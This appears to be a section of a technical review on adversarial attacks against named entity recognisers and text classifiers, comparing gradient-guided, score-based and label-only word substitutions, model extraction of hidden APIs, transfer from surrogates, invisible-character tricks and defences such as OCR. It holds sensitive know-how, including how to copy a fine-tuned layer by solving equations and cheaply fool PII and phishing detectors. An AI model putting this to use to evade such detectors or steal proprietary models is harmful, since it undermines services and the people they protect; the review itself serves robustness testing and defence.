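### Removing the gradient

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method and measures the difference. Jin and colleagues report two in an appendix. These are better evidence of the value of gradients than the comparisons with rival attacks, because the rest of the method stays the same.

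| Change to the attack | Dataset | Effect on attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose words at random | CoNLL-2003 | 5 points lower |
| Choose words at random | OntoNotes | 10 points lower |
| Keep Integrated Gradients, drop the separation step | CoNLL-2003 | Falls from 36% to 25% |

The appendix gives the first two losses as percentages, which probably means percentage points. It omits the number of words the attack could change in these tests and the variation in results between runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable a 5-point gap is.

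Removing the separation step caused an 11-point drop, more than twice the drop from giving up gradient ranking on the same dataset. If the random test also allowed one word per sentence, random choice would have succeeded on about 31% of sentences, compared with 25% for plain Integrated Gradients.

The kinds of words selected probably explain this. Plain Integrated Gradients hardly ever picks an entity word, and the OntoNotes results show that changing context words does much less damage than changing entity words. With separation, it picks entity words a little under a fifth of the time, about as often as random choice. The complete attack and the random one therefore select nearly the same mix of entity and context words, so the 5-point difference between them is a fair estimate of what the ranking adds. A tester without gradients could get the benefit of separation more easily by making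 sure that some of the changed words belong to entities.

The gradient may help more in reducing the number of edits. When Jin and colleagues ran RockNER on CoNLL-2003, it also reached a success rate of 54%, but it changed 29% of the tokens, compared with 22% for their own attack. Adversarial training with examples from their attack raised F1 under attack by 8%, compared with 5% for examples from Bert-Attack.

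Gradients also save queries, though the paper's comparison overstates the saving. CLARE, an attack that tries substitutions and insertions throughout the sentence, needed about 33 queries for each successful attack and could make up to 512. Jin and colleagues count at most ten for their own attack, one for each candidate sentence. This count leaves out the many gradient evaluations behind the ranking, which are easy for someone who owns the model but still require running it.

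### Five ways of choosing a context word

Chen and colleagues tested word choice more directly. They changed only context words and compared five ways of selecting them:

- at random
- by part of speech, taking nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs
- by grammatical dependency, taking words linked to an entity in the sentence's parse
- by chunk, taking words in noun phrases close to an entity
- by gradient, taking words that interact strongly with an entity according to Integrated Hessians

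In the main comparison, the attack replaced each selected word with a random synonym from WordNet. Changing five words per sentence lowered F1 by roughly 10% to 20%. Choosing words by gradient or at random did the most damage. Choosing by part of speech was usually the least effective, even though RockNER uses this rule for context words. Choosing by dependency links worked well when the attack changed only a few words, but lost its advantage as the number rose.

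Random choice produced sentences less similar in meaning to the originals than the gradient did. In NER, a sentence whose meaning has changed is more likely to have different correct tags, so part of the drop in F1 from random choice may come from changes in the correct tags rather than from model errors. The gradient's advantage could then be larger than the F1 figures indicate. People would need to check the tags of both sets of sentences to settle this.

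Chen and colleagues also found that F1 fell much further, at only slightly lower similarity, when they filled the gaps with a language model's predictions instead of synonyms. This improvement does not require a gradient. Both kinds of replacement did less damage on W-NUT 2017, whose short, misspelled posts already give a recogniser little reliable context.

Chen and colleagues don't make clear which model supplied the gradients. The recogniser they attacked was the smaller standard BERT with an added tagging layer, fine-tuned on each dataset. But they write that they took the gradient from "the pre-trained BERT" model, which, taken literally, is the public model before it had learned to tag anything. That model has no tag scores, so they would have had to differentiate some other output, and they don't name one. The phrase may be a loose description of the fine-tuned recogniser.

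If the literal reading is correct, this is the closest published work on NER comes to testing surrogate gradients. It would still be weak evidence that the gradients transferred, because random choice did similar damage without using any model.

### Letting the gradient choose the replacement

Both papers use gradients only to decide which words to change. Neither tests HotFlip's method, in which the gradient also picks the new word. The nearest evidence comes from part-of-speech tagging, which labels every word as a noun, verb and so on, and therefore has the same label-shift problem as NER.

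*Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (Han, Zhang et al., 2020) compared a simple gradient attack with one that needs no gradients from the tagger. The gradient attack shifts the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, then replaces a word with the one closest to its shifted embedding. It can take only one step, because the changed sentence may have different correct tags, and without knowing them the attacker has no valid loss to differentiate.

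Their own attack trains a network to rewrite whole sentences. Training rewards the network when the attacked tagger disagrees with two other taggers that agree with each other, and also when the new sentences are fluent and keep the original meaning. When people checked 50 sentences, they found a genuine tagging error in 52% of those from the rewriting network and 16% of those from the gradient attack.

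This was a weak form of gradient attack, without the repeated search or candidate testing of later methods, so the result doesn't show that gradients are useless for choosing words. The finding about scoring may be more important. When Han and colleagues treated the agreement of the two other taggers as the correct answer, the gradient attack appeared to succeed on 71.6% of sentences, over four times the rate that people found. Even unaltered sentences had an apparent error rate of 45.7%.

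Some results outside NER favour gradients more strongly. *WADBERT* (2026) presents a detector of malicious web requests and tests it against five attacks. The only attack that ranks words by gradient had the highest success rate on both datasets. The attacks also differ in other ways, so this comparison, unlike the ablations by Jin and colleagues, can't isolate the effect of the ranking.

### Copying a hidden model

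A tester who still wants gradients can get them from a surrogate, which may be an existing public model or one trained to imitate the service. To train an imitation, the tester sends the service many texts, records its answers and trains a local model to reproduce them. Researchers call this model extraction. The tester can then run any white-box attack on the surrogate and try the resulting texts on the original. The attack has transferred if those texts fool the original too.

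He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested both stages in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*. They fine-tuned BERT on two tasks that judge the sentiment of Trustpilot and Yelp reviews, and two that identify the topic of news stories and blog posts. They treated each resulting model as a hidden service that returns a probability for every class. The attacker started from the public version of BERT and didn't have the services' training data, so it queried them with Amazon reviews or CNN and Daily Mail articles.

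The copy of the news classifier was 90.5% accurate with one query per training text, compared with 94.5% for the original. With a tenth as many queries, the copy was still 89.1% accurate. The blog classifier was harder to copy with few queries, and its copy's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 36.8% when the number of queries dropped from about 7,100 to 710. At Google's prices at the time, one query per training text would have cost between $7.10 for the blog task and $520 for Yelp.

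He and colleagues then used gradients on the copy to find the most influential words, and put typing errors into them. They also ran three attacks without gradients on the copy. The figures below are the shares of texts that the original service misclassified:

| Task | Unaltered texts | Attacks without gradients | Gradient-guided typos | Gradient-guided typos, service returns labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
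| Trustpilot | 14.5% | 18.4–27.5% | 48.6% | 40.2% |
| Yelp | 4.4% | 16.3–18.5% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| News topics | 5.5% | 16.1–25.6% | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Blog topics | 2.9% | 34.7–52.9% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

Gradients computed on a copy can therefore produce texts that fool the original. It is less certain how much of the advantage comes from the gradients, because the attacks also make different kinds of edits. He et al. didn't test the same typos in randomly chosen words, the comparison that reduced the gradient's apparent value in NER.

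The last column matters most to a customer with prediction-only access. Hiding the probabilities weakened both the copying and the attack but stopped neither. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) had already shown that simpler models can be extracted from class labels alone. Adding random noise to the probabilities protected the service better, but enough noise to cut the news attack from 47.5% to 20.0% also lowered the service's own accuracy from 94.5% to 76.4%.

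*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) showed that an attacker can copy a service's model without any of its training data. The paper's most expensive extraction cost about $500. *MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) produced closer copies with fewer queries by filtering a public text collection for relevant passages and then choosing a representative sample of them.

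More recent attacks need very few queries. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate on a hidden model's labels for only 50 texts. Their targets included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which may answer "happy" when the permitted label is "joy", so they grouped similar texts and labels into a few broad clusters and trained the surrogate to predict the cluster. With one query to the hidden model per attacked text, they reached success rates of up to 50.8%. A language model used for entity recognition can vary its type names in the same way, calling a firm a "company" in one answer and an "organisation" in the next.

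*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) prepares its attack without querying the hidden model. It adds a small classification layer to GPT-2, trains it on a different dataset for the same task as the hidden model, and uses gradients from this surrogate to steer GPT-2 as it writes a new version of each text. The success rate was 54.6% on one dataset of sensitive information but only 0.7% on a dataset of spam emails. The method keeps the first half of each text and rewrites the rest. This may preserve a label such as "spam", but in NER it would remove or replace any names in the second half, so the original entity labels would no longer apply.

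### The missing test on entity recognisers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that extracts a copy of an entity recogniser, attacks the copy using gradients and measures how often the original fails on the same inputs. He et al. left more complex language tasks to future work. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reviews transfer attacks on text classifiers, topic models and chatbots, but not on NER systems.

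In one respect, a recogniser should be easier to copy than a classifier, because its output for a 20-word sentence implies a tag for every word, while a sentiment classifier returns a single label. Labelling about 14,000 sentences, the size of the CoNLL-2003 training set, would cost about $14 at the rate He and colleagues used for Google (about $1 per thousand queries). However, most of the tags would be O, and rare entity types might appear too seldom for the copy to learn them.

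Transfer is harder to predict. A copy can agree with the service on almost every word and still depend on different clues when it labels a name. Label shift, where an edit changes the correct label, can also make an attack appear to transfer when neither model has made an error. For example, if the edited sentence is "Lee met Jordan" and both the copy and the service label Jordan a person, both are right. A tester would need to separate such cases from shared errors, and the classification studies offer little guidance on how often label shift would occur.

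### What helps an attack transfer

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) concerns models that combine images and text. It explains transfer through the directions of the surrogate's and the hidden model's gradients. A change made on the surrogate transfers if it also raises the hidden model's loss.

For a word swap, the straight-line estimate from HotFlip makes this concrete. The surrogate picks a word for which its own *g* · (*e′* − *e*) is large. The effect on the hidden model depends on that model's gradient and embeddings:

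$$\Delta J_{\text{hidden}}\approx g_{\text{hidden}}\cdot(e'_{\text{hidden}}-e_{\text{hidden}})$$

In the toy example, the surrogate estimated that replacing "visited" with "met" would raise the loss by 1.1. Suppose the difference between the two words in the hidden model's embeddings is (−0.5, 0.9). If the hidden model's gradient is (−0.6, 0.4), its loss rises by 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66, and the attack may well transfer. If its gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the loss falls by 0.16, and the swap makes the model more confident in its original answer.

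The models are more likely to agree if their designs are similar. He et al. attacked six news classifiers with hidden parameters, using copies based on BERT-base. RoBERTa and XLNet are related language models that differ from BERT in their training and in how they split words.

| Hidden model | Share of altered texts misclassified |
|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 47.5% |
| BERT, larger version | 42.7% |
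| RoBERTa, smaller version | 36.4% |
| XLNet, smaller version | 34.4% |
| XLNet, larger version | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 27.7% |

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied what affects transfer more systematically, using 63 classifiers. They altered texts to attack one model, tested them on another and varied one feature of the models at a time. The baseline was pairs of models that differed only in their random starting weights. For one attack on news stories, changing how text was split into tokens lowered the transfer rate by 29 points from this baseline. Changing the network architecture lowered it by 20 points, the word embeddings by 9 and the number of layers by 7. The order was the same on movie reviews and for a second attack, whose losses were all 5 points or less. Both attacks used scores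 rather than gradients, so the size of these effects may differ for HotFlip.

It makes sense that tokenisation matters for names. One model may have "Watney" as a single token while another splits it into two, so a spelling change will affect their inputs differently.

Transfer also depends on which model the texts were made on. In the same attack on news stories, texts made on the BERT family fooled LSTMs, an older type of network, 35.7% of the time, but texts made on LSTMs fooled the BERT family only 19.0% of the time. Simple surrogates can still work. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) used full access to an LSTM to find short phrases that lowered the accuracy of a separate BERT classifier by 14% to 51%.

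Relying on a single surrogate is risky because its attacks may transfer poorly. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture and training data but different random weights, and found noticeable differences in how well their attacks transferred to 100 other models. Attacking several surrogates at once reduces this risk, since a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Yuan and colleagues averaged the logits of a few varied models and found that the attacks transferred much better than those from a single model. *SEP-Attack* (2026) extends the idea by trying many weightings of the surrogates and selecting the texts that seem most likely to transfer.

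According to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), attacks that aim for any wrong answer transfer much better than those that aim for a particular one. It should therefore be easier to make a PII detector mislabel a name in some way than to make it miss the name altogether.

### Services built on public models

Many companies build a service by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it on their own data. They keep the fine-tuned parameters secret, but anyone can obtain the original ones. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (Pal and Tople, 2020) calls this setting "grey-box", because the attacker can inspect the public model but can only query the part that the company added.

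Such a service may have few secret parameters. Suppose a company leaves the smaller BERT unchanged and adds one layer that converts its 768 output numbers per token into nine logits, one for each tag. Only that layer's 6,912 weights and nine constants are secret. A tester can run the public BERT on any sentence to get the 768 numbers. Each logit that the service returns then gives a linear equation whose 769 unknowns are the 768 weights for that tag and its constant.

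In principle, 769 suitable tokens, or about 40 sentences of 20 words, provide enough equations to solve for the whole layer. Probabilities work as well as logits because they determine the logits up to a constant shared by all nine tags, which doesn't affect the output. The tester would then have a complete replica and could compute the service's exact gradients. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* used this kind of equation-solving against simpler models.

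Real services are usually harder to copy. They may round their scores or return only one score per entity. Fine-tuning also often changes all the layers, so the public model's 768 numbers no longer match the service's. If the service uses a CRF, the tester would also have to recover its table of transition scores.

An approximate replica can still be enough. Pal and Tople attacked classifiers built on public GloVe word embeddings, using the class probabilities from a limited number of queries. They trained a separate model to estimate how strongly each word pushes the classifier towards a class, then used the estimates to choose replacements. The attack succeeded on 97% of movie reviews and 80% of texts in a fake-news task. Against a fake-news detector built on BERT, they got 78% of real stories classified as fake just by shortening them. Shortening a story changes it more than swapping a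 word does, but the result shows that an attacker can exploit a simple clue without access to the hidden layers.

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the weaknesses of the original model. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined ten pairs of text classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In each pair, one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. Attacks on the fine-tuned version succeeded for 78.6% of the samples with which an attack had fooled the original, compared with 58.2% of ordinary samples. The paper's introduction gives 71.3% instead of 78.6%. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the fine-tuned model received the same altered text, as transfer in the strict sense requires, or a fresh attack on the same starting text.

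Work on images gives a cleaner comparison. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, contains a public image encoder called CLIP-L/14. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that attacks succeeded most often when they used that same encoder as the surrogate. With the least similar encoder tested, the best attack succeeded only 19.6% of the time. Learning which public model a provider started from may therefore help someone testing a hidden recogniser more than a better attack algorithm would.

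## Which "black-box" attacks still read the model's scores?

A tester who can see a recogniser's scores can delete a word, run the model again and measure how far the score of the correct tag falls. This requires neither a gradient nor a surrogate model. Several attacks labelled "black-box" depend on this comparison, although some of their steps work without scores.

### Deleting a word instead of computing a slope

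Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, define the importance of word *i* as the drop in score when the attacker removes it:

$$\Delta_i=f(X)-f(X\setminus w_i)$$

*X* is the text and *f* is the model's score for the correct label. The research covered text classifiers, which assign one label to each text. For a named entity recogniser, *f* can be the score of the correct tag for one entity token.

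In an invented example, the recogniser gives B-LOC a probability of 0.90 for "Jordan" in "Lee visited Jordan". Without "Lee" the probability is 0.88, and without "visited" it is 0.35. Importance is therefore 0.02 for "Lee" and 0.55 for "visited", so the attack tries to replace "visited" first.

Label shift affects this ranking too. "Lee Jordan" looks like a person's full name, so a drop in the recogniser's confidence in B-LOC is reasonable. The attacker doesn't count the shortened sentence as a success, but the ranking still directs the search towards words whose replacement may change the correct label.

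Unlike a gradient, deletion measures the effect of an actual change to the text, so it can identify an important word even when the gradient is near zero. But deletion can miss words that provide the same evidence. If either of two words is enough to identify Jordan as a country, deleting just one barely changes the score.

The number of queries grows with the length of the text. A 20-word sentence takes 21 queries, one for the original and one for each deletion. Testing 50 replacements for the top word brings the total to 71, compared with 600,000 for trying every word at every position. However, deletion only shows where to make a change, so the attacker still needs a thesaurus or a language model to suggest replacements, whereas HotFlip uses the gradient to rank the whole vocabulary.

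Ghosh and Rusert use fewer queries by deleting half the text at a time. They keep searching the half whose removal lowers the score more, until one word remains. Finding the first word takes about 2 × log₂(*n*) queries for a text of *n* words. In tests on 1,000 film reviews, this took 17 queries on average instead of 231. The method often finds different words than ordinary deletion does, though. In 583 of the reviews, the word that ordinary deletion ranked first wasn't among the first ten that their method found.

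This method would be less useful for attacking a named entity recogniser. It saves only about ten queries on a 20-word sentence, and removing the half that contains "Jordan" would leave no tag for "Jordan" to score, so the search would have to keep the target entity in every fragment.

### A search guided by confidence

SeqAttack, the toolkit by Simoncini and Spanakis, adapts attacks on text classifiers to recognisers. The score that guides its search, called the goal function, is an average over the sentence's *m* entity tokens:

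$$G=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}g_i,\qquad g_i=\begin{cases}1-p_i&\text{if the tag is correct}\\1&\text{if the tag is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of the correct tag for token *i*. If three entity tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the goal is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.23. If an edit makes the recogniser mislabel the third token, the goal rises to (0.1 + 0.2 + 1) / 3 = 0.43.

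Simoncini and Spanakis fine-tuned the smaller standard BERT on CoNLL-2003 and attacked it. They selected 256 test sentences in which the model got at most 10% of the entities wrong, and allowed each attack 512 queries and 120 seconds per sentence. All the attacks used the stricter goal function, which doesn't count flips between B and I tags.

They compared four methods:

- DeepWordBug misspells words by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting letters. Version I may alter any word, while version II must leave entities alone. A subscript gives the maximum number of letter edits.
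- BERT-Attack replaces context words with suggestions from BERT.
- CLARE also uses a language model, but it can insert words as well as replace them.
- SCPN paraphrases the whole sentence.

| Attack | Words it may alter | Attack success rate | F1 under attack | Modification rate | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug-I<sub>5</sub> | Any | 78% | 49% | 24% | 77% |
| BERT-Attack | Context | 44% | 79% | 22% | 84% |
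| CLARE | Context | 37% | 79% | 70% | 86% |
| DeepWordBug-II<sub>30</sub> | Context | 30% | 87% | 21% | 83% |
| DeepWordBug-II<sub>5</sub> | Context | 27% | 89% | 18% | 86% |
| SCPN | Whole sentence | 18% | 91% | 66% | 59% |

Before the attacks, F1 was 98%. Whether DeepWordBug could misspell entities affected its success rate far more than how many edits it could make. Two versions with a limit of five edits differed only in whether they could misspell entities, and their success rates were 51 points apart. When the attack could not change entities, raising the limit from 5 to 30 edits added only 3 points.

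BERT-Attack also made the recogniser report entities that weren't there, which the attack's success rate doesn't measure. Recall fell only to 88%, but precision fell to 72%. (The paper calls the second figure accuracy, but the reported F1 matches only if it is precision.) For every 100 true entities, the recogniser found 88 and reported about 34 that were wrong. Some of these were probably fragments or mislabelled versions of the 12 it missed, but many must have been invented. The goal function ignores invented entities, so the search produced them by accident, and a search designed to do so might produce many more.

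### Training on the altered sentences

Simoncini and Spanakis then trained a recogniser on 5,000 CoNLL-2003 sentences, a third of the training set. They attacked it on its own training data, added some of the altered sentences to that data and retrained it from scratch. They tested each new model against the same kind of attack that had produced its extra examples.

| Attack | Extra training examples | F1 on unaltered test set | F1 under attack | Attack success rate |
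|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug-I<sub>5</sub> | 0 | 90% | 51% | 89% |
| DeepWordBug-I<sub>5</sub> | 500 | 90% | 72% | 84% |
| DeepWordBug-I<sub>5</sub> | 2,000 | 90% | 79% | 82% |
| BERT-Attack | 0 | 90% | 89% | 20% |
| BERT-Attack | 500 | 91% | 94% | 16% |
| BERT-Attack | 1,000 | 91% | 94% | 12% |

Training on misspellings raised F1 under attack by 28 points but lowered the attack success rate by only 7. The goal function may explain the gap, because these tests used the looser version, which counts a flip between B and I as a success even when scoring by whole entities would show no error. F1 is probably the better measure of how much the training helped.

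BERT-Attack's results also show how much success rates depend on the test conditions. The attack succeeded on 44% of sentences against the fully trained model but on only 20% against the model trained on a third of the data. The looser goal function should have made the second test easier, but the attack had 60 seconds per sentence instead of 120, so it may have run out of time more often.

### Misspellings compared with gradients

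DeepWordBug-I<sub>5</sub> uses no gradients and succeeded on 78% of sentences. The best gradient-guided attack by Jin and colleagues succeeded on 54%, and they left DeepWordBug out of their results table. They describe their attack rates as comparable to those of existing methods, which is true of BERT-Attack and RockNER but not of DeepWordBug. Their figures for BERT-Attack exactly match those of Simoncini and Spanakis, so Jin and colleagues may have used the same test sentences or copied the earlier results, which would make the omission harder to explain.

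Still, the 24-point gap doesn't measure how useful scores are compared with gradients, because the attacks make different changes. Jin and colleagues replace an entity with a real one of the same category, while DeepWordBug misspells it. One edit turns "Mars" into "Cars", which is not a place, so a recogniser would be right to drop the label. Five edits can turn any five-letter name into any other five-letter string. The edit limit is the only constraint that Simoncini and Spanakis describe for this attack, and they consider the sentences it produces unlikely to occur in practice.

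The attacks also had different limits. DeepWordBug could query the model 512 times per sentence, while Jin and colleagues tested at most ten finished candidates. Their attack mostly changed context words, which both papers found less effective than changing entities. Neither paper makes a fair comparison, which would apply the same misspellings to words chosen by gradients and by scores, with equal numbers of queries.

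The comparison shows that an attacker can reach a high success rate on this benchmark without gradients. An auditor who wants to know how a recogniser handles misspelled names should test misspellings directly rather than assume that a gradient-based attack is the most severe test.

### Aiming at one entity

In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) call their setting black-box because the attack needs no knowledge of the training data, parameters or architecture, but their context attack uses the recogniser's logits (its raw scores for each label). They attack one entity at a time because different entities in a sentence may depend on different context words. (The 2025 paper on tweets by Subedi and colleagues has the same short title.)

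The attack ranks words by deletion. Let *F*<sub>Y</sub> be the logit of the correct tag *Y*, and *X*<sub>−w</sub> the sentence without word *w*. If the recogniser still predicts the correct tag after the deletion, the importance of the word is:

$$I_w=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{-w})$$

If the deletion leads to a wrong tag, *Ȳ*, the formula adds the rise in the logit of that tag:

$$I_w=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{-w})+F_{\bar Y}(X_{-w})-F_{\bar Y}(X)$$

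Suppose deleting "visited" lowers the B-LOC logit of "Jordan" from 5 to 3 and raises its B-PER logit from 1 to 4. The recogniser now labels Jordan a person, so the importance of "visited" is (5 − 3) + (4 − 1) = 5. If deleting "Lee" lowers the B-LOC logit to 4.6 and the tag stays correct, the importance of "Lee" is 0.4. For an entity of several words, the attack adds up the importance scores calculated for each word in the entity. It doesn't change other entities or stop words such as "the".

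The attack then takes the words in order of importance and finds up to 50 synonyms for each. A synonym must be the same part of speech as the original, and the new sentence must score at least 0.8 for similarity to the old one. The attack runs the recogniser on the remaining candidates. If the recogniser gets the whole entity wrong on any of them, the attack picks the one most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that brings the recogniser closest to getting the entity wrong, judging by the tags and the logits, and moves to the next word.

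Dirkson and colleagues trained three copies of the smaller BERT on each dataset, with different random seeds, and averaged the results. On CoNLL-2003, the attack made the models mislabel 36.3% of the entities completely and another 51.0% partly, meaning at least half of the entity but not all of it. In one example, replacing "bought" with "purchased" after "The Republic of China" left only "China" labelled as a place. On W-NUT 2017, the figures were 42.2% and 51.6%. One replacement was enough in more than 75% of cases.

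For a PII detector, the share of names that lose their label matters more. On CoNLL-2003, 47.4% of the fully wrong entities had lost their label and the rest had the wrong type, so the attack hid about 17% of the entities it targeted. On W-NUT 2017, it hid about 26%.

These figures may include label shift, because Dirkson and colleagues asked four people with a background in linguistics to grade the grammar of the altered sentences but not to check the entity labels. On a five-point scale, the context attack lowered the average grade on CoNLL-2003 from 3.51 to 3.05 for one judge and from 4.34 to 3.68 for another. Some of the synonyms were clearly wrong. The candidates to replace "surfed" in "surfed the Internet" included "paddled", and the attack replaced "vie" in "to vie for top UN post" with "existence", because *vie* is French for "life".

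### How much the ranking helps

Dirkson and colleagues also ran the attack on CoNLL-2003 without the importance ranking. The share of fully wrong entities fell from 37.3% to 9.5%, and the share of partly wrong ones from 52.8% to 20.1%. They concluded that the ranking is crucial. This conclusion seems to conflict with the small differences that Jin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found between random choice and gradients.

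The order in which the attack tries words is unlikely to account for the whole drop. As described, the attack continues until it succeeds or runs out of words, so a random order should make it slower and lead to more changes, but it would still reach the important words. Instead, the version without ranking changed only half as many words, 6.9% compared with 13.8%. It may have stopped after fewer attempts, but the paper doesn't explain what replaced the ranking.

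The successful changes also followed a pattern that a tester could use without scores. Most of the changed words were within one or two words of the entity, and many were verbs. Replacing a common word with a rare synonym, such as "healthy" with "salubrious", was especially effective. Distant words mattered mainly in lists, where the other items indicate what kind of thing each one is.

### Recognisers for biomedical text

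The same attack worked on recognisers that find diseases and chemicals in scientific text. Dirkson and colleagues compared BERT with two versions for specialists. BioBERT continues BERT's training on biomedical papers and keeps its vocabulary, while SciBERT was trained from scratch with its own vocabulary. The table gives the share of entities that the context attack made fully wrong:

| Dataset | Entity types | BERT | BioBERT | SciBERT |
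|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI disease | Diseases | 20.2% | 20.9% | 26.4% |
| BC5CDR | Diseases and chemicals | 38.8% | 37.9% | 45.0% |

SciBERT was the most vulnerable on both datasets. On BC5CDR, the attack made another 53.3% of its entities partly wrong, so fewer than 2% were unaffected. Dirkson and colleagues suggest that SciBERT's specialised vocabulary may handle general English synonyms less well. BioBERT was about as vulnerable as BERT, despite having had far more biomedical training.

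### Replacing the entity

Their entity attack is much simpler and doesn't use the model's scores. It draws 50 random entities of the same type from the dataset, removes those that change the sentence too much according to the similarity measure, and runs the recogniser on the sentence with each remaining one. The attack succeeds if the recogniser mislabels any replacement. A customer who sees only predicted entities could run it.

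The attack succeeded for 97.5% of the entities in CoNLL-2003, 89.5% in W-NUT 2017, and over 99% in both biomedical datasets. *Knowledge discovery from patient forums* (Dirkson, 2022) summarises this as BERT getting 89.5% to 99.4% of entities wrong when rarer entities replace them.

That summary overstates how badly the recognisers did, because the attack needs only one failure in up to 50 attempts. If a recogniser had an independent 7% chance of mislabelling each replacement, it would mislabel at least one of 50 replacements 97% of the time. The result shows that almost every sentence has some replacement that causes an error, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary replacement does. The successful replacements were significantly rarer than the originals in every dataset except CoNLL-2003.

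On CoNLL-2003, 78.8% of the errors were wrong types and 21.3% were missed entities. Some of the wrong types may be label shift, because a replacement drawn from the same type doesn't always keep that type in a new sentence. For example, the dataset labels the football club Caen as an organisation. If the attack replaced "Microsoft" with "Caen" in "the company's offices in Paris and those of Microsoft", a recogniser could reasonably take it for the city.

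### Changes that readers can't see

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, avoid most label shift by changing how a computer stores the text and not how it looks on the screen. They use four techniques:

- inserting invisible characters, such as a space of zero width
- replacing letters with lookalikes, such as the Latin "A" with the Cyrillic "А"
- storing letters in a different order, with control characters that display them in the original order
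- inserting a letter followed by a backspace character, so that neither appears on the screen

The search uses differential evolution, which begins with 32 random sets of changes. In each round, it mixes existing sets to create new ones and keeps a new set if it does at least as well as the one it would replace. After up to ten rounds, it returns the best set. The search needs no gradients and takes roughly 350 queries if the program stores earlier results.

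They attacked a larger BERT recogniser trained on CoNLL-2003, then the default NER model on Hugging Face. Using 500 test sentences, they tried to make the model output each of the four entity types in turn. With five changes, the most successful technique worked up to 90.2% of the time. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the tokeniser discarded them or the training data had included them.

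The 90.2% success rate is hard to compare with the others because Boucher and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the recogniser gave at least one token the target label. If the target was the person label, a sentence in which the recogniser correctly found a person would meet this criterion before any change. The attack could also succeed by adding a false entity while leaving every true one intact. SeqAttack's goal function ignores this kind of error, so the two papers measure nearly opposite weaknesses.

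The description of the NER experiment doesn't specify whether the search used the model's scores or only its labels. TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, includes a version that requires a score for every predicted entity. That version lowers the total confidence of all entities of a chosen type, which tends to hide them, while the original experiment tried to produce them. Because their aims differ, the TextAttack version doesn't show whether the original search used scores.

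You can defend against these attacks without changing the recogniser. Boucher and colleagues turned altered sentences into images and used optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text back before translating it. This blocked all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or backspaces, and most of those that used lookalikes. It also lowered a standard measure of translation quality by 6.2% on normal text, because OCR sometimes misreads letters.

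### A developer's test without the weights

*PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) builds this defence into a phishing detector. The system first renders the email and reads it with OCR, so hidden characters never reach its BERT-large recogniser. The recogniser finds who the email claims to be from and what it asks the reader to do. The system then compares the claimed sender with the sending address.

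They assumed that an attacker wouldn't have the weights of a deployed system, so they tested it with changes that don't require them. On their 385 test emails, the recogniser's detection of sender names hardly changed:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT inserts a word before the name | 89% | 87% |
| Delete a letter | 91% | 92% |
| Replace a letter | 94% | 94% |
| Swap letters | 90% | 91% |
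| Repeat a letter | 92% | 92% |

The starting rates differ because each change was possible only in some of the emails. All four letter changes come from DeepWordBug, which succeeded on 78% of sentences in SeqAttack. The results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues had trained their recogniser on misspelled names, and because it had to find senders' names without sorting them into four types. They also don't describe using the model's scores to find the most damaging misspelling, so their test may show only how the recogniser handles typical misspellings.

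The misspellings did more damage to the next component, which matches each name to a list of known organisations. An auditor who tested only the recogniser would miss this weakness. With an ordinary BERT model, correct matches fell from 100% to between 15% and 22%. A version that reads individual characters still matched between 73% and 92% of names correctly.

Liu and colleagues also released their model checkpoints publicly, so an attacker could compute gradients for the published recogniser even if an organisation that retrained it kept the new weights secret.

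### What stops working without scores

The searches differ in what they read from the recogniser:

| Search | Recogniser attacked | Output it reads | Step that fails without scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqAttack | BERT-base, CoNLL-2003 | Probabilities of the correct tags | Ranking words and keeping edits that haven't yet caused an error |
| Dirkson and colleagues, context | BERT-base, BioBERT and SciBERT, four datasets | Logits of the correct and predicted tags | Ranking words and choosing among synonyms that leave the tags unchanged |
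| Dirkson and colleagues, entity | The same | Predicted tags | None |
| Boucher and colleagues | BERT-large, CoNLL-2003 | Not specified for NER | If it used scores, comparing sets of changes that give the same output |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT-large, emails | Predicted tags, to measure the result | None, since they describe no search |

The example of three entity tokens shows what SeqAttack would lose. Suppose two edits each lower the probability of the third token's correct tag, but only the two together make the recogniser mislabel it. Without scores, a correct tag adds 0 to the goal and a wrong one adds 1:

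| Edits | Probability of the third tag | Goal with scores | Goal without scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0 |
| First only | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0 |
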